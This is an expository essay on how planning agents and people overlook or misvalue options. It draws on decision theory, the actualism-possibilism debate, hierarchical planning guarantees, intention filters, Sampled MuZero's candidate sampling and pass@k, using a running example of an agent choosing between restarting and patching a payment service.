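An agent that values each coarse option by its best case will always choose the one that contains the best fine option, but it can still do worse than if it had chosen another. A weighted average equals its largest term only if all the weight is on that term (or on others equal to it), so PATCH is worth 10 only if the agent is certain to test. If the agent chooses PATCH and then patches as it usually does, it gets 2.6 on average, 3.4 less than it would have got by restarting.

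Best-case valuation is therefore right only if whoever or whatever carries out the plan can tell the versions apart and will pick the best one, using the same values as the planner. A lower-level routine that compared the three ways of patching would meet this condition. So would a planner that works out the details before it acts, which is why some planning algorithms use best-case values. An agent can also choose the right option despite valuing it incorrectly, as it does here if it would test seven times in ten.

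Worst-case valuation suits an agent that needs a guarantee, for instance because one bad version would do irreparable damage. Other agents lose a lot of value by using it. If restarting were worth only 0.5, they would still choose it over a patch worth 2.6 on average.

An agent that cannot say how likely each version is can use intervals. It takes a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each option's average value under each distribution, and counts an option as better only if it does better under all of them. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of a test is between 0.1 and 0.7, with the other two methods in their old proportions. PATCH is then worth between about 1.7 and 7.2 and RESTART is worth 6, so neither counts as better. This is not a tie, because a small improvement to one option would break a tie, and raising RESTART to 6.5 would still leave neither better.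 If the agent can narrow the chance to between 0.1 and 0.4, PATCH is worth at most about 4.5 and the agent should restart.

Coarse outcomes raise the same difficulty as coarse options. "The service recovers" covers both a lasting recovery and one that fails again next week. An agent can divide the outcome further, but each part will still contain outcomes of different value, and the number of parts grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, and the agent must assign a probability and a value to each.

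However, a wide interval may only mean that the agent has not thought for long. It may already have all the relevant facts but not have combined them. Its unawareness then comes from limited computation, and more thinking will narrow the interval. Chess programs handle this kind of limit by searching longer when their preferred move keeps changing.

This idea has a mathematical form. Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better RESTART is than PATCH, and let R be the expected sum of the squared changes that further thought will make to that estimate. If the agent cannot predict the direction of those changes, the probability that further thought eventually reverses the ranking is at most R / (R + v²), by Cantelli's inequality. With v = 3.4 and R = 4, this bound is about 0.26. If R falls as the agent deliberates, it can stop once the bound is low enough. To estimate R, though,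 the agent has to assume something about the considerations it has not yet thought of, such as that the most important ones tend to come to mind first.

An agent that merges several patches into one option, PATCH, may be unable to predict whether more thought will raise or lower its estimate of the *average* patch. But it can predict that any change in its estimate of the *best* patch will be upward, because dividing PATCH can reveal a version worth more than 2.6 and cannot make the best version worth less. Cantelli's inequality therefore limits how likely the agent is to change its ranking of RESTART and PATCH as wholes, but not how likely PATCH is to contain something better than RESTART.

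### What an agent could do and what it would do

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether to value an option by its best case. As Louise explains, *possibilism* values each option by the best outcome it could have, and *actualism* by the outcome it would actually have. The standard example is a professor who never writes what he agrees to write. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), he is asked to review a student's paper before a job talk. If he agreed and wrote the review, the student would get a first-rate job offer. If he declined, someone else would give mediocre comments and the student would get a second-rate offer. If he agreed and did nothing, the student would get no offer. Possibilists think he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing he can do, while actualists think he ought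 to decline.

An agent that would certainly patch blind is in much the same position. Possibilism favours PATCH, while actualism favours RESTART. Participants in the debate usually write as if there is always a fact about what someone would do. Averaging is a natural way to extend actualism to cases where there are only probabilities.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can produce the worst outcome, as it does if the professor agrees. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and perhaps also a conditional obligation to decline if no review will follow. They reply similarly about a friend who knows the professor's habits and advises declining. Fred Feldman argues that good advice can even be false. In his example, lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what we say, so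 we should not tell him to turn right. The part of an agent that selects PATCH or RESTART is more like the friend than the professor, because another part will act on its selection. Even a possibilist could therefore accept that the selecting part should account for the other part's habits.

Actualism has trouble with consistency because it implies both that the professor ought to say no and that he ought to say yes and then write, and he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter, who defended actualism in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), reply in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes. They point out that the professor ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he ought to say no, so he could still do everything he ought.

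Jackson and Pargetter also separate how to value options from which options to compare. To find out what someone ought to do at a given time, they recommend comparing all the most specific relevant actions. To find out whether someone ought to do one particular thing, they compare it only with what the person would do instead. Ralph Wedgwood objects that if an act is awful and something better is available, the person ought not to do it, even if they would otherwise do something still worse. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) considers this disagreement merely semantic, because everyone agrees on which act is best and on which of the two bad acts is less bad. That seems right about the word "ought", but for a planner, the choice of which options to compare determines whether the agent restarts or tests the change.

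But the professor and the service agent fail for different reasons. The encyclopedia describes Holly Goldman's test of ability, on which a person can now do something later only if, wanting now to do it later, they would do it. The professor fails this test in the harder versions of the example, because no present intention would lead to a review. The service agent passes, since it would test the patch if it wanted to, but it has not considered testing. A firmer commitment might help the professor, but the agent needs a more detailed list of options.

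### When the description changes the probabilities

Under Jeffrey's rule, the value of PATCH does not depend on how one divides it. With two parts, tested and untested, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.75, which is again 2.6. This is because the probability of "untested" is the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

People's judgements often lack this property. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, give the example of a health insurance plan that covers surgery. A customer might pay more for it if the contract listed "laminotomy" and "other surgeries" separately, although the cover is identical. In their model, a person gives each event E a weight ν(E). When a description divides the possibilities into E₁, …, Eₙ, the person's probability for Eᵢ is

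ν(Eᵢ) / (ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)).

Describing an event as a whole or as a list of its parts makes no difference if the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole. If they add up to more, listing the parts makes the event seem more likely. The mathematician d'Alembert made a mistake of this sort about two tosses of a coin. He gave equal weight to three cases: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. This makes the probability of at least one head 2/3 instead of 3/4, because the first case contains two of the four equally likely sequences.

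Ahn and Ergin divide up the states of the world, but their formula can also describe beliefs about how one will carry out an option. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to every way of patching it has listed. With the original three ways, PATCH is worth (10 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 4, and the agent restarts. If someone replaces the single entry for testing with three kinds of test, each worth 10, PATCH is worth (10 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 2) / 5 = 6.4. An agent that has to choose between RESTART and PATCH as wholes will now patch, even though it is no more likely to test than before. Splitting an entry can change a choice by distorting the agent's expectations as well as by giving it a new option.

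A change in judgement after such a split doesn't prove that the person was unaware of the parts. Ahn and Ergin discuss an experiment in which car mechanics' diagnoses depended on whether a list named the components of a part, although the mechanics had surely heard of them all. In another experiment, people's estimates of the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week depended on whether they thought of the other six days separately or as a group, although they knew about all six. But ignorance seems to make the effect stronger. Duke business students' estimates of Harvard law graduates' salaries depended heavily on how finely the experimenters divided the salary ranges, but the division had much less effect on their estimates for graduates of their own programme.

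### Knowledge that a choice does not use

An agent may even know that testing makes patches safer and still fail to use this knowledge when it compares RESTART with PATCH. One explanation, from Hoek's *Questions in Action* (2022), is that a belief is an answer to a particular question and guides action only in choices that raise that question. In Hoek's example, a sphinx offers to make Tom rich if he can name an English word ending in "mt", and he cannot think of one. That night he correctly spells "dreamt" in a letter home. Tom could answer the question of how to spell a word he already had in mind, but the sphinx had asked him which words have a certain ending.

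Hoek represents questions as partitions of possible worlds, as Fritz and Lederman do in their model of attention. A choice raises a question if a complete answer would settle what every option is worth. PATCH is worth 10 in worlds where the agent would test and 0 in worlds where it would patch blind, so the choice between RESTART and PATCH raises the question of how the agent would patch. If the agent splits PATCH into its three versions, it chooses how to patch instead of having to predict it. Each option on its list then has a fixed value, so the question no longer arises.

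Hoek also discusses an experiment by Kahneman and Frederick showing that estimates of a whole can conflict with what people believe about its parts. One group of students at the University of Arizona estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit, and their median answer was 200. Another group estimated the number for Michigan, which includes Detroit, and their median answer was 100. On Hoek's account, someone can have a firm view about Detroit and none about Michigan until they connect the two questions. Similarly, a planner could have good estimates for particular ways of patching but an estimate for PATCH that does not match their average.

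Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, object that Hoek still credits people with too much knowledge of what their beliefs imply, and that he ties belief too rigidly to action. If they are right about the second point, an agent made to face the question of how it would patch may still not use what it knows about testing.

### Carrying out a harmful version

Coarse options can hide bad versions as well as good ones. Suppose restarting is worth only 1. The agent now chooses PATCH, correctly valuing it at 2.6, and half the time it patches blind, which is worth 0. The agent never compared the blind patch with restarting, and would have rejected it if it had. An observer who sees it patch blind might conclude that it preferred this to a restart, when it only preferred PATCH as a whole.

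Rare harms are especially easy to miss if the agent learns the value of PATCH from experience. Suppose that one patch in a hundred also deletes the payment records, an outcome worth −500, and that the other patches still average 2.6. The true average is then 0.99 × 2.6 − 0.01 × 500, or about −2.4, so the agent should restart. But the probability that none of its first 50 patches deletes any records is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. In that case, the agent will probably still value PATCH at about 2.6 and choose it.

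Worst-case valuation does not prevent this, because the worst outcome is missing from the set the agent considers. But avoiding the harm requires less than finding the best patch, because the agent only needs to recognise the patches that delete records and rule them out. PATCH is then worth 2.6 again, even if the agent never learns to tell a tested patch from a blind one.

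## When planning with abstract actions keeps the best plan

An agent that values PATCH by its average can miss the tested patch because it chooses between PATCH and RESTART before working out how to patch. Many planning programs work out the details first. They use coarse options, which researchers usually call *abstract actions*, to organise the search, and replace them with concrete steps before acting. Under certain conditions, such a planner will always find the best plan its model allows.

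### Why planners group actions

Planners group actions mainly to save time. If b actions are available in every situation and a solution takes n steps, a planner that tries every sequence may have to examine about bⁿ of them. *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* (Bergmann and Wilke, 1995) restates Richard Korf's argument that if an abstract plan divides the problem into k independent parts, with solutions of lengths n₁, …, n_k, the planner has to examine only about bⁿ¹ + … + bⁿᵏ sequences. With ten actions and an eight-step solution, dividing the problem into two four-step parts reduces the number of sequences from 100 million to 20,000. The parts have to be independent because otherwise solving one may undo another and force the planner to go back.

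In one example, a program must raise a counter from 0 to 8, one unit at a time, and many other actions are also available. If the planner treats 0 to 3 as low, 4 to 7 as medium and 8 to 11 as high, its abstract plan has two actions, from low to medium and from medium to high. *Refining* the plan means replacing each abstract action with concrete steps. Four increments take the counter to 4, the first medium value, and four more take it to 8.

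In reinforcement learning, the best-known kind of abstract action comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call it an "option", but they mean a routine of several steps, not simply a course of action that an agent could take. Their examples include picking up an object and going to lunch. As Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues (2008), in *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions*, restate the definition, a routine of this kind has three parts:

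- a set of states in which the agent can start it,
- a policy that selects actions while it runs, and
- a condition that determines when it ends.

Adding routines to a planner's list doesn't remove any plans, as long as the single actions stay on it. But a planner that can use only routines loses every plan that is not a sequence of them.

### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

Suppose a robot in a storeroom must reach a charger. Its designer divided the task into LEAVE THE ROOM and GO TO THE CHARGER. The room has two doors and a hatch, but the designer forgot the hatch, so LEAVE THE ROOM can end only at a door.

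| Exit | Steps to the exit | Steps from there to the charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far door | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Hatch | 5 | 2 | 7 |

A *hierarchically optimal* policy is the best of all the policies that fit the designer's hierarchy. With this policy, the robot leaves by the far door and takes 10 steps in total. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask has the best policy for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The near door is the quickest way to complete LEAVE THE ROOM, so the robot uses it and takes 13 steps in total. Neither policy uses the hatch, which would bring the total to 7 steps.

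MAXQ, a learning method by Thomas Dietterich, aims for recursive optimality. It calculates the value of doing action a in state s as part of subtask i as

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that V is the expected reward while a runs, and C is the expected reward for completing subtask i afterwards. In LEAVE THE ROOM, C covers only the remaining steps to a door. The ten steps beyond the near door belong to the next subtask, so C does not include them.

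Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* justifies this weaker aim on the grounds that an agent can then solve each subtask without considering the larger task it is part of. The robot can learn once how to leave the storeroom and use the same policy on every errand. If the designer includes the destination in the state used for LEAVE THE ROOM, the robot can learn to use the far door when it is going to the charger, but it then has to learn the subtask separately for each destination.

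This change would not help with the hatch. The paper on MAXQ says that a programmer's hierarchy may be unable to represent the optimal policy. The robot can make every movement needed to climb through the hatch, but no plan in its hierarchy contains those movements in the right order, so the hatch is an option missing from the hierarchy.

### Whether the planner can fill in an abstract plan

An abstract plan may turn out to be impossible when the planner tries to fill in the details. Under the *downward refinement property*, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a concrete one, so it never has to give up an abstract plan and look for another.

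*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) defines a related property for agents that may not know everything about their situation. An abstraction is *sound* if, among other things, whenever the high-level model guarantees that a plan is possible and achieves its goal, the detailed model guarantees that at least one way of carrying out the plan is also possible and achieves the goal.

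In their example, an agent must take a shipment from a warehouse to a café. In the high-level model, route A leads from the warehouse to a junction, and routes B and C lead from the junction to the café. Priority shipments cannot take route B, and the model doesn't specify whether this shipment has priority. The only plan guaranteed to work in this model is therefore to take A, then C, and then deliver. The detailed model replaces each route with two roads and divides delivery into unloading and getting a signature. It also includes facts that the high-level model omits, such as a road closure.

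Soundness guarantees that the plan will work, but not that it is the best one. PATCH meets the same standard if the agent can always patch blind. Banihashemi and colleagues also define *complete* abstractions. An abstraction is complete if, whenever the detailed model guarantees that some way of carrying out a sequence of high-level actions will work, the high-level model also guarantees that the sequence will work. But if a short cut to the café belonged to none of the three routes, no sequence of high-level actions would include it, so the agent would never consider it even though the abstraction could be both sound and complete.

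### Bounds that protect the best plan

In 2007, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe introduced *angelic semantics*, which describes an abstract action by what the agent could achieve if it chose the refinement well. The name reflects the assumption that the agent, not an opponent or chance, makes this choice. The planner can therefore judge an abstract action by its best case, as long as it finds the refinement that achieves that case before acting.

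*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) treats an abstract action as a set of concrete plans. For example, one action in its navigation problem contains every path that stays in one region until it ends in another. The *valuation* of an abstract action is the lowest cost of any plan in it that leads from a given starting state to a given end state, or infinity if no such plan exists. Calculating this cost exactly may be as hard as solving the original problem, so the planner uses a lower and an upper bound instead.

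They call an abstraction *admissible* if it meets two conditions:

1. Every concrete plan in an abstract action also belongs to at least one of that action's refinements.
2. The true lowest cost of every abstract action lies between its lower and upper bounds.

The planner starts with a single abstract action, ACT, which contains every concrete plan. At each step, it either refines an abstract plan, by replacing part of it with more specific possibilities, or prunes one, by discarding it and every concrete plan it contains.

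Refining cannot lose the best plan, because ACT contains that plan to begin with. By the first condition, whenever the planner splits a set that contains the best plan, at least one of the resulting sets also contains it.

Pruning is also safe if the planner discards a set only when its lower bound is above another set's upper bound. The other set then contains a plan that costs less than every plan in the discarded set, by the second condition, so the discarded set cannot contain an optimal plan. If the planner also discards sets whose lower bound equals another set's upper bound, it may lose one optimal plan but keeps another, so an optimal plan remains after every step. The search can stop once it finds a concrete plan that costs no more than the lower bound of every remaining set.

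Suppose the storeroom robot refines ACT into three abstract plans, one for each exit, and calculates these bounds on the total number of steps.

| Abstract plan | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by the near door | 11 | 15 |
| Leave by the far door | 9 | 12 |
| Leave by the hatch | 6 | 8 |

The robot can discard both doors without working out either route in detail, because their lower bounds are above 8. If the refinements of ACT left out the hatch, the first condition would fail and the robot would use the far door. It would also use the far door if it wrongly believed that the hatch route took at least 13 steps. It would then discard the hatch, because the far door takes at most 12.

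Marthi, Russell and Wolfe had already shown that their search algorithm finds the best refinement of ACT. This guarantee is called hierarchical optimality, and better plans may still exist that are not refinements of ACT. Vega-Brown and Roy prove that if the abstraction is admissible, the algorithm finds the best sequence of concrete actions in the model. Both results require every action to have a lower bound above zero.

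This requirement causes difficulties when regions touch, because the lower bound on the cost of moving between them can be zero. The planner may then keep refining plans that circle between them at no apparent cost. Forbidding it to return to a region could exclude the best route, which sometimes leaves an irregular region and comes back. Vega-Brown and Roy instead set circular plans aside and reconsider them if further refinement shows that they are no longer circular.

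A planner can often find useful bounds on the cost of plans without examining them individually. In one of Vega-Brown and Roy's problems, six closed doors block a robot's way to its goal, and it has to press six switches. It could press them in 720 orders. The planner finds the lowest-cost network of paths that connects the switches, and no order can cost less than this network. With their abstractions, Vega-Brown and Roy found near-optimal plans in problems with 10¹³ states.

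The approach also works when the results of actions are uncertain. *Theoretical Foundations for Abstraction-Based Probabilistic Planning* (Ha and Haddawy, 1996) defines an abstract action by a range of possible probabilities and effects. The action's expected utility is therefore an interval, and the planner can discard a group of plans if their interval lies below another group's.

In the payment example, PATCH is worth between 0 and 10 and RESTART is worth 6, so the planner can discard neither without more detail about PATCH. It therefore refines PATCH, finds that the tested version is worth 10, and discards everything else. The overlap between the intervals left the choice undecided only for an agent that had to choose between RESTART and PATCH as wholes.

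Ha and Haddawy give three ways of calculating the possible results of an action, and the more practical ones are less precise. They prove that the range each method calculates always includes the true range, so a wider range may slow the planner down but does not make it discard the best plan.

### Error bounds for abstract policies

Some planners save more time by accepting a small loss. Isaza and colleagues group states into clusters and use routines that take the agent from one cluster to a neighbouring one. They bound the difference between v, the expected cost of reaching the goal under a concrete policy, and ṽ, the cost that the abstract model predicts for an abstract policy. In simplified notation,

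‖v − ṽ‖ ≤ D / (1 − γ) + λε / (1 − γ̃).

The left side is the largest difference at any state, after each difference is divided by its state's weight. D is the largest difference between a state's cost and the average cost in its cluster, weighted in the same way. 1 / (1 − γ) is the greatest expected number of steps the concrete policy needs to reach the goal from any state. The loss from grouping states is therefore at most D times this number. If D is 0.1 and the number is 50, this loss is at most 5.

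The rest of the bound concerns the actions. ε measures how badly the abstract policy matches the concrete policy's costs and probabilities of moving between clusters. 1 / (1 − γ̃) is the clustered problem's counterpart to 1 / (1 − γ) in the original. λ measures how many more steps the concrete policy would need if it landed on a random state each time it entered a new cluster.

To judge an abstraction, one can apply the bound with the optimal policy as the concrete policy. The bound is small if the states in each cluster have similar costs and some abstract policy closely imitates the optimal one. If the storeroom robot's routines never use the hatch, no abstract policy can imitate the shortest route well, so ε is large and the bound allows for a large loss. The agent's actual costs may also differ from those the abstract model predicts, and Isaza and colleagues bound that difference only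 under a further condition on the routines.

In experiments, the method was about a hundred times faster than a leading planner that did not use abstraction, and its solutions were close to optimal.

### When the useful abstract plan is not the shortest

Even when a good abstract plan exists, the planner may not find it. Bergmann and Wilke give an example with three facts, E1, E2 and E3, each of which is either true (1) or false (0). An action changes one fact at a time, under these conditions:

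- E1 can change only when exactly one of E2 and E3 is true.
- E2 can change only when E1 and E3 are both true or both false.
- E3 can change only when at least one of E1 and E2 is true.

The planner cannot get from 000 to 001 by changing E3 alone, because E3 cannot change while the other two facts are false. The solution takes five steps: 000 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 001.

Many hierarchical planners make a problem abstract by ignoring some of its facts. If the planner ignores E1, the states show only E2 and E3, and the concrete solution becomes 00 → 10 → 11 → 01. This abstract plan is useful because it divides the problem into three short parts. But the abstract problem no longer includes the conditions on changing E2 and E3, so the planner can also go directly from 00 to 01. Planners usually look for the shortest solution, so they find the direct route first. Refining it means getting from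 000 to 001, which is the original problem.

Bergmann and Wilke consider three problems of this kind and three ways of ignoring one fact. All nine combinations have a useful abstract plan with three or four steps, but a standard hierarchical planner finds a shorter, useless one each time. Their system, PARIS, instead learns abstract plans from solved problems, though a person has to supply the abstract vocabulary.

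The planner in this example can still find the solution by searching the original problem, but it will have lost time. If many other actions are available and it has a deadline, it may run out of time before it finds the five-step plan.

### Actions outside the model

None of these guarantees covers actions missing from the original model. Suppose a planner for the payment service has an admissible abstraction, but its model contains only ways of restarting and patching. It will find the tested patch, worth 10, and can prove that no plan in the model is better. If messaging the owner would be worth 50, the agent gets 40 less than it could have, even though the proof is correct.

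Vega-Brown and Roy's planner has a similar limit. It samples positions at random and plans with movements to those positions, so it finds the best plan that uses these movements. As the number of samples grows, the quality of that plan approaches that of the best continuous path. More samples add movements to the model, but they never add a different kind of action, such as asking someone to open a door.

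### Plans that filter out new options

An agent may also ignore an option because it has already made other plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, recommend this up to a point. An agent that reconsiders everything after every change may still be deliberating when the situation changes again, so they propose a design in which existing plans limit what the agent deliberates about.

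In this design, one component proposes ways of carrying out the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options in response to changes in its surroundings. A *compatibility filter* removes options that conflict with existing plans. An *override* runs alongside the filter and can send an incompatible option on for deliberation if the option meets certain conditions. The agent then weighs that option against its existing plan. An option that neither component has proposed never reaches the override.

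How much the filter removes depends on how detailed the plans are. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book afterwards, because she could pay by card. But if her plan for the book already includes paying in cash, the two plans conflict, and the filter removes an option that the less detailed plan would have kept open.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible results with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to replace the picture tube of a faulty terminal and brings a new tube. When it arrives, it discovers one of the following.

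| What Rosie discovers | Reconsiders? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turns it up, which is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Yes | Repairs it, but deliberating cost more than the repair gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned, so the deliberation was wasted |
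| There is a spare tube, worse than the new one | No | Uses the new tube and loses nothing |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Uses the new tube and loses a better option |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would interfere with important work | No | Uses the worse tube but does better overall |

Rosie fails to choose a better tube in both of the last two cases, but only the first is a mistake overall. In the second, the time saved was worth more than the better tube.

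The agent can also lose a good option because the filter has to be quick, so its test for conflicts may be imperfect. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through some incompatible options and "clogged" if it blocks some compatible ones. For example, a clogged filter might block every task scheduled at the same time as a repair, including a software update that could run on another machine without Rosie's help. Rosie would then consider the update only if the override let it through.

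No override can avoid all such losses without causing some wasted deliberation. If an override let an incompatible option through exactly when deliberating about it would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt every option that got through without deliberating. Cariani adds, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, that the override has to take less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The override therefore has to rely on rough signs of which options are worth considering.

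Cariani describes experiments by Pollack and Ringuette in Tileworld, a grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes appear. Their override lets the agent consider a new hole only if it is worth more points than the current target by a set margin. But one of their deliberation methods also accounts for distance, dividing a hole's score by the sum of the agent's distance from the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it.

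Suppose the agent is heading for a ten-point hole ten steps away, and the one tile it needs is five steps from the hole. This hole's value is 10 / (10 + 2 × 5) = 0.5. An eight-point hole then appears two steps away, with a tile one step from it, so its value is 8 / (2 + 2 × 1) = 2. The agent would strongly favour the new hole if it deliberated, but an override that requires a higher score prevents it from considering that hole. A threshold low enough to admit this hole would also admit many that are not worth considering.

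In another set of Tileworld experiments that Cariani discusses, Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at different fixed intervals. Agents that never reconsidered before reaching their target did better when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating. When it changed very fast, agents that reconsidered at every step did best.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when it can tell, with almost no effort, that an incompatible option is good enough in some respect. In the example above, the agent could notice that the new hole is much closer and reconsider. But it could still miss an option that is slightly better in several respects and outstanding in none, even if deliberation would have favoured it overall.

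## Learned planners and the candidates they propose

A compatibility filter can only admit or block options that another component has proposed. In many recent planners, that component is a trained model, which tends to propose the kinds of action that did well in its training. The planner evaluates only those candidates, so it can plan even when there are too many possible actions to check them all, but it will usually miss a good action that the model rarely proposes.

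### The chance of leaving an option out

Let p be an option's proposal probability, and suppose the planner draws K candidates independently. Each draw misses the option with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. If the service agent's model proposes a rollback one time in a hundred and the agent draws 20 candidates, the probability that none of them is a rollback is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

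| Proposal probability | Missed by 20 candidates | Missed by 100 | Missed by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 0.01 | 82% | 37% | almost never |
| 0.001 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

If each candidate independently has a probability p of being a particular option, the agent needs about 3/p candidates for a 95% chance of including that option. For a rollback with a p of 1%, it needs 299. Suppose that after a certain kind of failure, a rollback is worth 12 and the best of the agent's usual candidates, a tested patch, is worth 10. With 20 candidates, the agent omits the rollback in 82% of these failures and loses 2 each time, which averages about 1.6 per failure.

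Plans with several unusual steps are much harder to find. If a plan has three steps and the model proposes each with probability 0.1 once the earlier ones are in place, it proposes the whole plan with probability 0.001. The formula also assumes the draws are independent. If the agent instead asks the model for a list of 20 *different* options, each entry depends on those before it, and a rollback may become more likely once the model has used up the obvious answers.

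### Sampled MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learns to predict the results of its actions and searches through these predictions before it moves. At every position in the search, it lists all the available actions. This is feasible in Go, which has 362, but not for a robot hand whose joints can take any angle. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, therefore developed Sampled MuZero, which works as follows:

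1. A neural network, the policy, gives each action a probability, and the program draws K actions from this distribution.
2. The program searches over the drawn actions only, visiting the more promising ones more often.
3. During the search, it weights the drawn actions to correct for the way it drew them.
4. It trains the policy to match the share of visits that each action received.

Suppose the service agent worked this way, with K = 20.

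| Action | Policy | Times drawn | Weight in the search | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Patch with a test | 0.30 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Free disk space | 0.09 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Roll back | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each position s, the search next visits the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

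Q is the action's average result so far, N counts visits, π is the policy's probability for the action, and c controls how much the policy matters. The search favours actions that have done well and actions with a high probability and few visits.

The correction replaces π in this formula. If β is the distribution the program draws from and β̂ is each action's share of the draws, the new weight is proportional to (β̂/β) × π. When the program draws from the policy itself, β and π cancel and the weight is β̂. A rollback then gets no weight in 82% of searches and at least 0.05 in the others. Its average weight is 0.01, the same as its probability under the policy. Hubert and colleagues prove that as K grows, the result approaches that of a search over all actions. But in any one search, the correction cannot give weight to an action the program did not draw.

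The last step carries the omission into training. The network computes each action's probability from a score, and each update changes that score roughly in proportion to the action's share of visits minus its current probability. The tested patch's score rises by 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 units, and the rollback's falls by 0.01, although the program has learned nothing about rollbacks.

A rollback can recover from this if the program sometimes draws it. Suppose that whenever it does, the search finds the rollback excellent and gives it 80% of the visits. Its score then rises by 0.79 in 18% of searches and falls by 0.01 in the rest, so it soon becomes a common proposal. If its probability were one in a million, however, the program would draw it in only about one search in 50,000, and every other search would push it down a little further. An action that the program never samples is never reinforced.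 (Its probability may still rise indirectly, because the network uses the same parameters in every situation and may learn to roll back in a similar one.)

Hubert and colleagues partly address this by adding random noise to the probabilities at the start of the search, so that the program occasionally reassesses unlikely moves. The program can also draw from a flatter distribution than the policy. If it draws in proportion to the square root of each probability in the table, the chance of drawing the rollback on each try rises from 1% to about 6%, and 20 draws miss it only 30% of the time.

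Hubert and colleagues trained versions of a Go program that sampled 15, 25, 50 or 100 of the 362 actions to search. With 50, the program came close to the strength of one that could search all of them, though they trained each version only once. This shows that omitting most moves weakens play only slightly on average, because most moves are bad. It doesn't rule out rare positions in which an omitted move is decisive, and a later attack on the Go program KataGo showed that a strong program can play very badly in unusual positions.

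Even a planner that lists every action may not evaluate them all. If c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, an unvisited action with a policy probability of 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The search will not select that action if another action's score is ahead by more than 0.1, and it may end before the bonus grows large enough to close the gap.

### Learned values and what people consider

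People seem to omit options for similar reasons. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning* (Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2025), people played a game in which they pushed cargo onto targets and kept a train from hitting it. In training, switching the train away from cargo was often useful, while pushing cargo in front of it only lost points. The test included two new kinds of problem. In one, the best action was to switch the train so that it hit low-value cargo instead of high-value cargo. In the other, the best action was to stop the train by pushing low-value cargo into its path.

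Participants solved 94.5% of the new switch problems but 62.5% of the push problems. In a second experiment, participants who had to finish within seven seconds solved 36.9% of the push problems, while those who had to wait seven seconds before starting solved 59.7%. Zhang and colleagues infer that people often failed to think of pushing, since its advantage is obvious to anyone who thinks of it.

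They also built a planner in which a neural network estimated the value of each action and a simulation then checked the actions, starting with those the network rated highly. This planner also did worst on the push problems, especially with few simulations. The network had misjudged both new kinds of problem. It overrated switching, so the planner simulated it early and corrected the estimate, but it underrated pushing, so the planner seldom simulated it and the error remained. When Zhang and colleagues removed the network's estimates, the planner no longer had particular trouble with pushing.

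### Pass@k

The sampling formula also underlies *pass@k*, a common measure of how well a language model does with several attempts at a problem. If each attempt at problem x succeeds with probability p(x), the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over a set of problems.

To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones and compute

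1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 256, the estimate is 0.8% for one attempt and 44% for 64.

A high pass@k means that the candidates usually include a correct answer, but the agent might not choose it. Pass@k also counts how many problems have a correct candidate, regardless of the method used, so it might not change if training removed the better of two ways to fix the payment service.

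### Problems gained and lost

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or code with tests. The training makes attempts that pass the check more probable. Researchers agree that it usually raises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, but disagree on whether it helps the model solve problems that were beyond the original, or *base*, model. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models often solve more problems than the trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem.

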